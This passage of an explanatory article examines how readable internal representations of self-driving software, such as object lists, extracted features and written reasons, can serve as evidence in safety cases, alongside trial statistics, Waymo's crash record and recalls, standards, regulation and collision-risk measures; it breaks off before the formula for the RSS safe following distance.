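# Transparent representations of autonomous vehicle behaviour as evidence for safety assurance

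## What transparent representations and safety cases are

A self-driving vehicle converts sensor readings into a driving plan many times a second, computing internal information along the way. A transparent representation is any part of that information that an engineer can interpret in terms of the driving task, such as the position of a cyclist or a forecast of where a lorry is heading. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Engineers can use crash counts and test miles as evidence in a safety case, and transparent representations add evidence about how the vehicle arrived at its behaviour.

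Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a white van stopped at a red light 30 metres ahead. The car slows and stops behind the van. An engineer reviewing the event might find a list of detected objects: a stationary van in the same lane and a red traffic light. There might also be forecasts that the van will stay still for the next few seconds. The software may have used these to compute a risk score, such as the three seconds left before contact if the car kept its speed. The neural networks also contain thousands of unlabelled internal numbers, in which the engineer may be able to isolate a hidden feature, a pattern that grows strong whenever a red light is in view. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, found such features in a small research model by altering the traffic lights and stop signs in its camera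 images. Some newer systems also write out a reason, such as "slowing for the stopped van at the red light".

Last comes the chosen path. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey, write it as a list of waypoints:

$$a_t = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{\Phi}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action chosen at time $t$, each $(x_i, y_i)$ is the position the car should reach at step $i$, and $\Phi$ is the number of steps. For the car behind the van, waypoints at one-second intervals might lie 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25 metres ahead. A reader can see from these that the car plans to stop smoothly five metres short of the van.

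### Three kinds of driving software

Few vehicles would offer an engineer all of this. What is there to read depends mostly on how the builders put the software together.

A modular stack divides driving among separate parts. Perception finds the objects, prediction forecasts their motion, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Because engineers had to specify what each part passes to the next, the object list and the forecasts are readable by default. If the car had hit the van, an engineer could check whether perception missed it, prediction wrongly forecast that it would pull away, or the planner chose a bad path despite correct information. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this ability to identify the malfunctioning module as part of the design's main advantage.

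However, only the interfaces between modules are readable. The perception module is usually a neural network, as opaque inside as any other. The interfaces also discard information. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives the example of modular software that compresses moving objects into three-dimensional boxes. A box records the van's position and size, but not that its rear doors are open and someone is unloading a sofa, a good sign that the van will still be there when the light turns green. Hu and colleagues add that errors pass from one module to the next, so a small mistake in perception can become a large one in planning.

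An end-to-end driving model is a single learned model, trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or direct controls. By default, engineers can read its output and little else. For example, the model that Gagvani and colleagues studied condenses one front camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction into a list of 384 numbers. From that list it proposes a set of candidate paths, scores each one and selects the best. An engineer can inspect the candidates and their scores, and might notice that driving on through the junction scored almost as well as stopping. But the model doesn't output a box around the van, and the scores don't explain why stopping scored better. Some designers therefore add intermediate outputs to their end-to-end models, such as predicted motion or a bird's-eye map of which patches of road are occupied.

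*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents the two designs roughly as a simple trade-off between transparency and performance. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, are less sure and allow that the trade-off may not exist.

A driving vision-language-action model takes camera images, can produce language and outputs a driving path. Hu and colleagues reduce the design to $a_t = H(F(x))$, where $x$ stands for the inputs (images, the vehicle's own state, perhaps an instruction in words), $F$ is a large vision-language model that combines them, and $H$ is a component that converts the result into an action. The text that such a model writes before or alongside its path is its reasoning trace. *ExploreVLA* (2026) places NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 among the most recent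 models of this kind because its designers closely tied a written chain of causes to the predicted path. Other designers use a slow language model for guidance and a separate, fast planner to drive. In these systems, the planner's actions can differ from the text even when the text is clear.

| What an engineer might read | Modular stack | End-to-end driving model | Driving vision-language-action model |
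|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | By default | Only if designers add the output | Only if added, or if the text mentions them |
| Forecasts | By default | Only if designers add the output | Only if added, or if the text mentions them |
| Risk score | If the planner computes one | Costs of candidate paths, in some models | Costs of candidate paths, in some models |
| Hidden features | By extraction from the learned parts | By extraction | By extraction |
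| Written reason | Only if extra software generates it | Only if extra software generates it | By default in many models |
| Chosen path | By default | By default, unless the model outputs controls directly | By default, unless the model outputs controls directly |

Real products don't fit neatly into these columns. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes a hybrid in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The parts of its model exchange learned numerical codes, and engineers can train the model as a whole. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road layout, which the company uses to check the vehicle's decisions while it drives. In a later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end model risks failures nobody can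 understand, and says that an independent onboard layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Both posts are the company's accounts of its own product, and neither reports how often the check catches a bad path. They do show one commercial reason for keeping readable parts in a learned system, which is to give a separate checker something definite to check.

### Readable by design, or extracted afterwards

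The van's entry in a modular object list is readable because engineers designed the software to produce it, in units they chose. A hidden feature becomes readable only after further work on the finished model.

Researchers can do that work in several ways. They can fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to a complicated one and read the surrogate's rules, an approach that Kuznietsov and colleagues include in their review. They can also train a probe, a small model that reads one chosen quantity, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, from the driving model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for one input). A sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to choose a quantity in advance. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains that networks often learn more features than they have dimensions, so a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things. To address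 this, the autoencoder rewrites the activations using a much larger dictionary of features and allows only a few to be active at once, in the hope that each will stand for one thing.

A person still has to decide what an extracted feature represents. Gagvani and colleagues labelled each group of features by taking the 50 scenes that activated it most strongly and noting the most common route instruction and the typical speed. This is sensible, but "slow, driving straight" is the researchers' description of the scenes. The model contains no such label, and a different description might fit the same 50 scenes equally well. Like an entry in an object list, an extracted feature can be wrong about the road, but the engineer can also misinterpret what the feature means.

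Extraction nevertheless gives some insight into the reasoning of driving models that have no language component. Gagvani and colleagues could identify some features of one such model and alter them. This is far from a full account of the model's reasoning, but it does not depend on the model describing itself. It also undercuts a claim that writers on language-based driving sometimes make. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), for example, states that end-to-end models without language offer no principled mechanism for inspecting their internal reasoning.

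### Readability and faithfulness

Readability is how well a person can understand a representation in terms of the driving task. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the behaviour. People often confuse the two, which causes much of the difficulty in using transparent representations as safety evidence.

The car behind the van had two good reasons to stop: the van and the red light. Suppose its written reason mentions only the light. An engineer can test whether the light mattered by making an intervention, a deliberate change to an input, a feature or a stated reason, and seeing whether the driving changes. Here she deletes the van from the recorded images, leaves the light red and runs the software again. If the car now drives on, it had stopped because of the van. The written reason was wrong about the cause, even though the light was red. The test also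 shows that the car may run red lights whenever it is first in the queue, which the engineer could not have learned from the written reason alone.

Outputs that designers add to a model should be treated with the same suspicion. During training, Gagvani and colleagues' model also has to estimate the distance to everything in the image. This encourages one component to preserve geometric information that the planner can use, but the planner does not take the finished depth map as an input. A depth map that puts the van at exactly 30 metres therefore shows that the distance was available inside the model, but not whether the planner braked because of it.

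Gagvani and colleagues argue in the same paper that earlier methods exposed additional outputs, such as occupancy maps and captions, but did not identify the internal features that the planner uses to generate or select a path. In their own method, they first change only the image, holding the car's past motion and route instruction fixed, to learn whether a feature responds to the scene. They then raise or lower the feature directly and measure the effect on the path's sideways movement, curvature and braking. The second step is needed because the planner might ignore a feature that responds to the scene.

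A modular stack has an advantage here, since its planner typically gets information about the van only through the object list. However, even a correct list does not show which entry made the car brake.

### What a safety case contains

The automotive industry's settled definition of "safe" is the absence of unreasonable risk. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and distinguishes the safety argumentation from the safety case, which engineers often treat as the same thing. The safety argumentation is the reasoning, which engineers often draw as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The safety case is that reasoning together with the documents, test results and context it refers to.

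A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the vehicle failing to brake for a stationary vehicle ahead. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the makers intend the vehicle to drive itself. The domain matters more as automation increases. Kuznietsov and colleagues explain that at automation level 3 a driver must be ready to take over when the car leaves its domain, whereas levels 4 and 5 do not rely on a human driver.

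A very small safety case for the car and the van might then fill three boxes.

| Box | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On city streets with limits up to 50 km/h, by day, in dry or wet weather, the risk that the vehicle runs into traffic waiting at a light is below an agreed limit. |
| Argument | The vehicle avoids the collision if it detects the waiting traffic early enough to stop, and if its planner brakes for what it detects. The tests cover both conditions across the stated domain. |
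| Evidence | Detection distances from recorded drives; simulations in which the car's actions change what happens next; braking trials on a test track. |

In this example, transparent representations provide the evidence, in the form of detection distances. Whether this evidence supports the claim depends on the argument connecting the two. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be false. This example has at least two. First, all the recorded drives may have taken place in dry weather. Second, the planner may brake for red lights rather than for waiting vehicles, so accurate detection distances would give no protection against hitting a van that has broken down at a green light. The second defeater is a doubt about faithfulness, and more detection data will not remove it.

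A full safety case is far larger. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes arguments about the product, the process that built it, its compliance with standards and law, the context, and the soundness of the argumentation itself. Evidence about a vehicle's internal representations belongs mainly to the product argument and cannot show, for instance, that the company investigates incidents properly.

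Regulation now gives manufacturers a reason to care about safety cases. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which are built around a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). An official told the news agency AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027 (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Much depends on the quality of each manufacturer's argument, because the draft rules did not prescribe a single bright-line performance metric, as the law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

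### The Sense-Assess-eXplain project

Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX), a project at the Oxford Robotics Institute, was an early, explicit proposal that readable internals could help to assure safety. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which the University of York runs with funding from the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, funded the project. The programme later published guidance on building safety cases for autonomous systems. In *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, Lloyd's Register Foundation called this guidance the first methodology to define a detailed process for the task.

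Gadd, De Martini and colleagues (2020), in *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)*, set out three strands of research. The sensing strand added scanning radar and microphones to the usual cameras and laser scanners, which rain, snow and darkness degrade. It also drew on satellite images and weather services. In the self-assessment strand, the vehicle would estimate how well its perception and navigation were working and adapt when they deteriorated. The researchers noted that standard neural networks are typically overconfident in their predictions, so the vehicle could not rely on the networks' own confidence estimates alone. In the causal explanation strand, the vehicle would report what it had perceived and how that had influenced its decisions.

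In a thought experiment in the paper, heavy rain makes the vehicle's cameras worse at working out where it is. The vehicle switches to radar for localisation and slows down. Its human driver receives a plain explanation that it has slowed down because of the rain and the slippery surface. A developer or auditor is told that camera localisation performance fell by 5%, so the vehicle changed to a radar method. The driver's explanation leaves out the change of sensor. The developer's explanation is much closer to usable evidence for a safety case because it includes a quantity and a threshold-like event that someone could compare with the logs.

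Gadd and colleagues wrote that transparent and interpretable representations would let developers analyse the robot's behaviour and "assure its safe autonomous operation", and that explanations would lead users to trust autonomous systems.

The 2020 paper states this as a research aim and does not test it. It describes ongoing work, and its reported results concern radar: estimating the vehicle's motion, finding its location, labelling the scene and releasing an urban dataset. In none of the experiments does a developer use an explanation to find a fault or support a safety claim. The paper lists the evaluation of explanations, and safety argumentation for systems based on machine learning, among the open issues. It also moves quickly from analysis to assurance. A developer who reads that the vehicle changed to radar learns something about one drive, but assurance would need evidence that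 the vehicle makes the change whenever it should, throughout its operational design domain, and that the logged reason was the real one.

The project went on to produce more than the paper had outlined. The University of York's page *Sense-Assess-Explain (SAX)* lists among the results types of explanation for different stakeholders and methods for generating explanations from a vehicle's perception and action data. The team also recorded an expert driver who talked through what they saw, expected and did. *Increasing trust in autonomous systems through explainability*, another York page, lists ten hours of this commentary within a dataset of 140 hours and more than 3,700 miles, and says it could help validate a system's design. Such commentary is good evidence of what a useful explanation should contain, but it records a human driver's reasons, so it cannot show that a vehicle's explanations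 are faithful to the vehicle's own computation.

Later Oxford work addressed how to explain collision risk. Lars Kunze, who led SAX, meanwhile repeated the original claim in a statement for the University of York. He used the fatal crash of a self-driving car into the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg as his motivating case, asking what information developers would have needed to debug the causes and what regulators would have needed for their investigation. His team had by then built and evaluated some of the technology, but he still wrote in the future tense that these representations "will enable" developers to assure safe operation. He did not specify which hazard they would be assuring against, on which roads, or to what level of risk.

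## Choosing the safety claim that the evidence must support

An engineer needs a safety claim that specifies a hazard, a set of roads and a limit on the risk. She cannot collect evidence for the general claim that a vehicle is safe, because she cannot tell which findings would count against it.

For example, American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of more than 3,000 robotaxis because they might slow or stop for such a bus and then drive past it. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations happened after the date by which Waymo said every affected vehicle had the new software, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

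Someone who says that the vehicles now handle school buses safely could mean at least four things.

| Claim | What it might say about school buses |
|---|---|
| Requirement: the vehicle meets a stated requirement | On city streets by day, the vehicle stays stopped until the red lights go off in more than 99% of encounters. |
| Reason: it does so for a reason that will hold in new conditions | It stays stopped because of the lights and the stop arm, so it will also stop in a new city for an unfamiliar model of bus. |
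| Warning: the system will detect a failure in time | If the cameras lose sight of the stop arm, a monitor notices while the vehicle can still brake. |
| Repair: engineers have found and removed a known fault | The cause of the recalled behaviour is gone, and the update has not introduced another fault. |

Driving tests are the most direct evidence for the requirement claim. Internal evidence can show by what margin the vehicle passed. For example, an engineer might find from a log that in 40 of 300 successful stops the software recognised the stop arm only in the last half second, and use those cases to decide what to test next. Internal evidence can't replace the count of stops, since a vehicle with perfect perception can still plan badly or have weak brakes.

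Internal evidence adds most when the claim is about the vehicle's reason for acting. Suppose that in every test a car ahead had also stopped for the bus. The test record would look the same whether the vehicle was responding to the bus or copying the car. An engineer can find out which by removing the car from the recorded images and running the software again. Researchers have found this kind of error in driving models, as a later section describes. But the engineer's result covers only the scenes she altered, and a vehicle that responds to the bus will still fail if low sun washes out the bus's lights, so she also needs some trials in the new conditions.

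The claim that a monitor can warn of failures depends on timing. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. An alert when a bus is 8 metres away may be accurate, but it comes too late. Signals inside the model might reveal trouble earlier than the vehicle's movements do. Engineers still have to cause failures deliberately and measure how many the monitor detects, how early it detects them, and how often it raises false alarms.

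When the claim is that a fault has been repaired, internal evidence can help to find the fault's cause. A vehicle that stops for a school bus and then drives on may have lost track of the stop arm, wrongly forecast that the bus was about to leave, or treated one completed stop as enough, as it would be at a stop sign. All three faults look the same from outside the vehicle. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA is investigating partly to identify the causes of the incidents after the fix. Even if the cause is convincingly identified, only new encounters with school buses can show that the behaviour has stopped.

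### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the failure rate must be below 1% and the vehicle has succeeded in every trial so far. A short calculation gives the number of successes needed to support the claim that it meets this requirement.

Let $p$ be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. An engineer who wants 95% confidence asks for enough trials that a system failing at rate $p$ would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

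$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

She takes logarithms of both sides and divides by $\ln(1-p)$. That number is negative, so the inequality turns round:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.01$ the right-hand side is 298.07, so she needs 299 trials without a failure. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and the answer is roughly $3/p$.

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent and represent the operational design domain. Driving past the same parked bus 299 times on one sunny afternoon is closer to one trial than to 299. A simulator can run thousands of varied trials overnight, but they support the claim only to the extent that the simulated cameras, buses and road users behave like real ones.

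The test is also hard to pass. A vehicle that fails in 0.5% of encounters, half the rate the requirement allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The engineer therefore needs more trials after a single failure, because it doesn't prove that the vehicle misses the requirement.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to road deaths. It treated each mile as a trial and used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. With $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, the formula gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

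Even this is a lower bound, because it assumes that nobody dies. The report's formula that allows for failures raises the requirement to about 435 million miles if there is one death, and to about 578 million if there are two. Measuring the death rate itself takes far more driving. If a fleet killed people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die.

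The number of miles a fleet must drive depends heavily on the benchmark. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives more recent figures of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A fleet with no deaths would need about 222 million miles to meet the American benchmark and about 575 million to meet the British one. The benchmark also varies with the type of road. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type is about five times that on the safest. A company that drives only on slow city streets should compare itself with human drivers on that type of road.

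### What the driverless fleets have shown

Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive 275 million miles before selling autonomous vehicles to consumers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, though they did so in a taxi service.

However, those miles included at least one fatal collision. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit him, according to *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo vehicles by August 2026, with Waymo at fault in none. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered by the published mileage.

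The count of deaths for the fleet has to include those that another driver caused, because the human benchmark includes every death, whoever was to blame. With even one death, 271 million miles are too few for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for one.

The evidence is strong for less severe crashes, which are much more common. The table gives crashes per million miles. Its first three rows are Waymo's own figures to June 2026. The last row comes from a study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body independent of Waymo. For that row, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports the percentage, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026) reports the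 two rates.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Crash that a person would typically report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, but the choice of benchmark might explain some of it. Both comparisons required judgement. IIHS researchers read 736 crash reports and kept only the 22% that they decided an ordinary driver would have taken to the police. Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the districts where its vehicles drive most, and raises the human injury figures because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. It does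 not adjust for the time of day.

The two sources differ most in Austin. IIHS found a crash rate there 4% higher than that of human drivers, though from a fairly small sample, while Waymo reports 84% fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries. They count different things over different periods, so both sets of figures can be right. Anyone who quotes a single percentage should say which outcome and benchmark it refers to.

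Koopman and Widen raise a subtler doubt, which they call a risk subsidy. New vehicles have better safety equipment than the average car on the road, such as automatic emergency braking, so a company could credit its driving software with a benefit that comes from the equipment. Waymo can partly answer this objection with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its vehicles had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The company describes the study as still under peer review.

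No other American company offers evidence like this. US firms must report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but it could not calculate crash rates without their mileage.

### What a software update does to the evidence

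The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same throughout the trials. An update changes the system, and may change $p$.

Strict engineers will restart the mileage count at zero after each software update. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week. At 4 million, a fleet would take 69 weeks to cover 275 million miles, and any update in that time would restart the count. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases. Its reasons are that smaller groups would give weaker statistics, that researchers have long pooled data when studying other safety technology, and that recent releases account for a growing share of the miles. Pooling is a fair way to assess whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but it provides much less evidence about a version released last week.

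Koopman and Widen call it problematic to add up miles across software upgrades, and point out that updates also undermine the independence of failures. One person's misjudgement of a school bus does not spread to other drivers, but a faulty update gives every vehicle in the fleet the same misjudgement at once, and could cause a cluster of serious crashes before the company withdraws it. A forecast that assumes failures are random and independent would not account for this risk.

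Internal evidence can help an engineer argue that some of the miles driven with the old software version still support the safety claim for the new one. She can run both versions on the same recorded drives and compare their object lists, forecasts and plans. If the outputs differ only near school buses, she has some grounds for carrying over the evidence about motorway merges. The argument is easier to make for a modular stack than for an end-to-end model, where retraining may change every output slightly. The argument also assumes that small differences stay small once the vehicle's actions change the scene, which recorded drives can't test.

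A claim that a repair worked needs its own count of encounters. Suppose the old software failed at one school bus in 50. To show with 95% confidence that the new software fails at fewer than one in 500, engineers need 1,497 encounters without a failure. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the news reports don't include the number of buses the vehicles met, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. In its reply to the inquiry, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but some of those months were summer holidays with few school buses on the road, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees it.

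Waymo has had similar trouble with freeway roadworks. It recalled vehicles in June 2026 after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November it issued another recall because vehicles might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. By then California had barred the vehicles from its freeways, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The company said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Crash rates would therefore not have revealed the fault.

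### What the standards ask for

Five technical documents shape most safety arguments for self-driving vehicles. Four come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the fifth, UL 4600, is an American standard about safety cases for autonomous products. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) summarises the ISO documents, and *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains how several of the five treat safety cases.

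| Document | Concern | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | A controlled process from concept to decommissioning, and a safety case that compiles what the process produced |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a stop arm in low sun | A search for the conditions that trigger such failures, and criteria for how much risk may remain |
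| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Safety goals for the AI's behaviour, checks on training and test data, monitoring during driving, and an assurance argument |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving systems, particularly at levels 3 and 4 | An overall safety framework that joins the other ISO documents |
| UL 4600 | The whole autonomous product | A safety case, an analysis of how each change affects it, and indicators that show when a claim may have become false |

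The school-bus fault could fall under ISO 26262 if a computer malfunctioned, or under ISO 21448 if every part worked as designed but the design was inadequate. Internal evidence can help engineers decide which standard applies.

Neither summary lists explaining a network's individual decisions as a requirement. Both summaries are short, so an engineer who wants to claim conformity should check the standards' own clauses. The standards require an argument supported by evidence, and readable network internals are one kind of evidence she may offer. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, add that conformity alone can't justify an end-to-end model, because such new technology lacks validated standards.

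Traceability is the traditional demand closest to explainability. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, explain that in conventional development an engineer can link each requirement to a particular piece of hardware or software. In a neural network, no separate part holds the rule about stopping for school buses. A transparent representation could restore some of that link by showing where the network registers a bus's stop arm and how the planner uses that information.

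UL 4600's indicators keep internal evidence in use after release. Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and traffic violations, from leading ones, such as the rate of perception failures, which provide data sooner. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a person detector that misses somebody in five successive frames, which would signal that a claim in the safety case no longer holds. Such an indicator requires an output that can be read and counted, and its predictive value needs checking against later crashes.

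### What the law asks for

A law can require a company to report what happened, argue that its vehicle is safe, or explain how its model reaches decisions. Each duty can exist without the others.

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes, but not to provide a safety case or an account of the model. NHTSA can open an investigation and seek a recall once a problem appears, which is how the questions about school buses arose.

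The United Nations rules of June 2026 go further, because they require a safety case, which is a convincing argument that the vehicle is safe. A manufacturer could support this argument by making its neural network's internals readable, but the rules do not by themselves require this. The manufacturer could instead rely on test results and a sound development process.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to imposing a duty to explain, because it requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Locherer and colleagues write that, under the Act, an outside assessor will review the technical documentation and data sets for AI safety components in industrial machinery, and may ask for further evidence or for access to the model. Giving the assessor that access is still different from explaining the model.

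Road vehicles mostly fall outside these provisions, because Article 2 of the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval law. For fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426 requires recorded driving data, an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept and an audit of its safety management. None of these requirements obliges the manufacturer to explain why a network selected a manoeuvre.

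The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Like Waymo's comparison, it is a test of behaviour, so a company could try to meet it with an opaque model.

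### The case for judging by outcomes

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US Governors Highway Safety Association, responded to the IIHS study by arguing that people should judge autonomous vehicles by consistent data over millions of miles, not by a single viral video, Smart Cities Dive reports.

If a city could license only one of two vehicles, a modular one with clear object lists and the same injury rate as human drivers, or an opaque one with an injury rate 82% lower on the same streets, it should choose the opaque one. Road results also reflect the whole vehicle, including faults that nobody thought to look for, whereas internal evidence covers only what engineers chose to inspect. A readable display can give people unjustified confidence if the planner doesn't use the information it shows.

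Koopman and Widen reply that a good total can hide an unacceptable pattern. In their example, a fleet halves road deaths, but everyone it kills is a child getting on or off a school bus. Someone who judges safety by outcomes can accept the point and count more kinds of outcome. Waymo does this to some extent by reporting 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists, so its passengers are not gaining safety at the expense of people outside the car. Passing a stopped school bus or driving into a closed lane could also reasonably count as a bad outcome, whether or not anyone was hurt.

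The harder problem for the outcomes view is that its evidence arrives late. A company has to decide whether to release software that has no record yet, and whether to enter a city where it hasn't yet driven. Waymo itself says that it uses its safety case, which it completes before a release, to determine what is "safe enough", and that it uses crash data as a check afterwards.

The value of an opaque system's driving record depends on how closely its future driving will resemble its past driving. On familiar streets, with nearly unchanged software, a long and good record deserves more confidence than a readable design with little testing. The record counts for less after a major retraining, or on a freeway with lanes closed for roadworks. Evidence from the system's internal representations can then help show whether the vehicle still responds to the right things, provided that engineers have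 tested whether those representations control the driving.

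## Representing collision risk as quantities engineers can check

Driving software can express collision risk as a quantity, such as the seconds left before contact or the gap the car needs behind the vehicle ahead. An engineer can recalculate the quantity from the car's log, compare it with what happened next, and check whether the car acted on it. The four main kinds of risk measure differ mostly in what they assume about other road users.

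| Measure | Inputs | What engineers can verify | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Distance and closing speed, sometimes acceleration | The arithmetic, and whether alerts came early enough | Everyone keeps their present speed or acceleration |
| RSS safe distance | Both cars' speeds, a response time, limits on acceleration and braking | A proof that a car obeying the rule won't hit the car ahead | The measurements are correct and nobody exceeds the limits |
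| Reachable sets | Positions, speeds and physical limits, sometimes traffic rules | That the planned path avoids every place another road user could be | The software has detected everyone and nobody exceeds the limits |
| Likelihood and severity | Features of the situation, and probabilities that link them to harm | Whether events happen as often as the model predicts | The model includes the factors that matter |

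### Time to collision

Time to collision is how long two road users have before they touch if they keep their present course and speeds. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that followed the SAX project, writes it as

$$T_1 = -\frac{d}{\dot d}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between their closest points and $\dot d$ is its rate of change, which is negative while the gap is closing. A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a stopped van 30 metres away would reach it in 3 seconds at that speed.

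This version ignores braking. If $\dot d$ itself changes at a steady rate $\ddot d$, contact happens when the gap reaches zero:

$$d + \dot d\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\ddot d\,t^2 = 0, \qquad t = \frac{-\dot d \pm \sqrt{\dot d^2 - 2\ddot d\,d}}{\ddot d}$$

Suppose the car brakes at 2 m/s². The quantity under the square root is 100 − 120 = −20, so the equation has no real solution, which means the car never reaches the van. It stops after 5 seconds, 5 metres short of the van. In such cases Omeiza defines the measure as the time of closest approach, which here is also 5 seconds. An engineer who finds "5 seconds" in a log therefore needs to know whether it is the time until a crash or the time until a safe stop.

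Two vehicles whose paths cross may reach the crossing point at different times and never touch. To avoid false alarms in these cases, the thesis adds a test called looming, which tracks the other vehicle's edges as seen from seven points on the car. If the left edge moves left while the right edge moves right, the other vehicle is filling more of the view and the two vehicles are on a collision course.

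Time to collision is least useful when two cars are close together at the same speed. If both travel at 20 m/s with 5 metres between them, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite. Yet if the leader brakes hard, the follower will hit it in little more than a second.

### The safe-distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model covers this case by calculating what would happen if the leader braked. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the original paper, points out that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, because a car hemmed in on all sides can't escape a neighbour that swerves into it. RSS instead formalises a driver's duty of care, requiring that the vehicle not cause a crash so long as other road users behave within reasonable limits.

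The rule for following another car gives a minimum distance. In the form that *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) uses, with simpler symbols, it is

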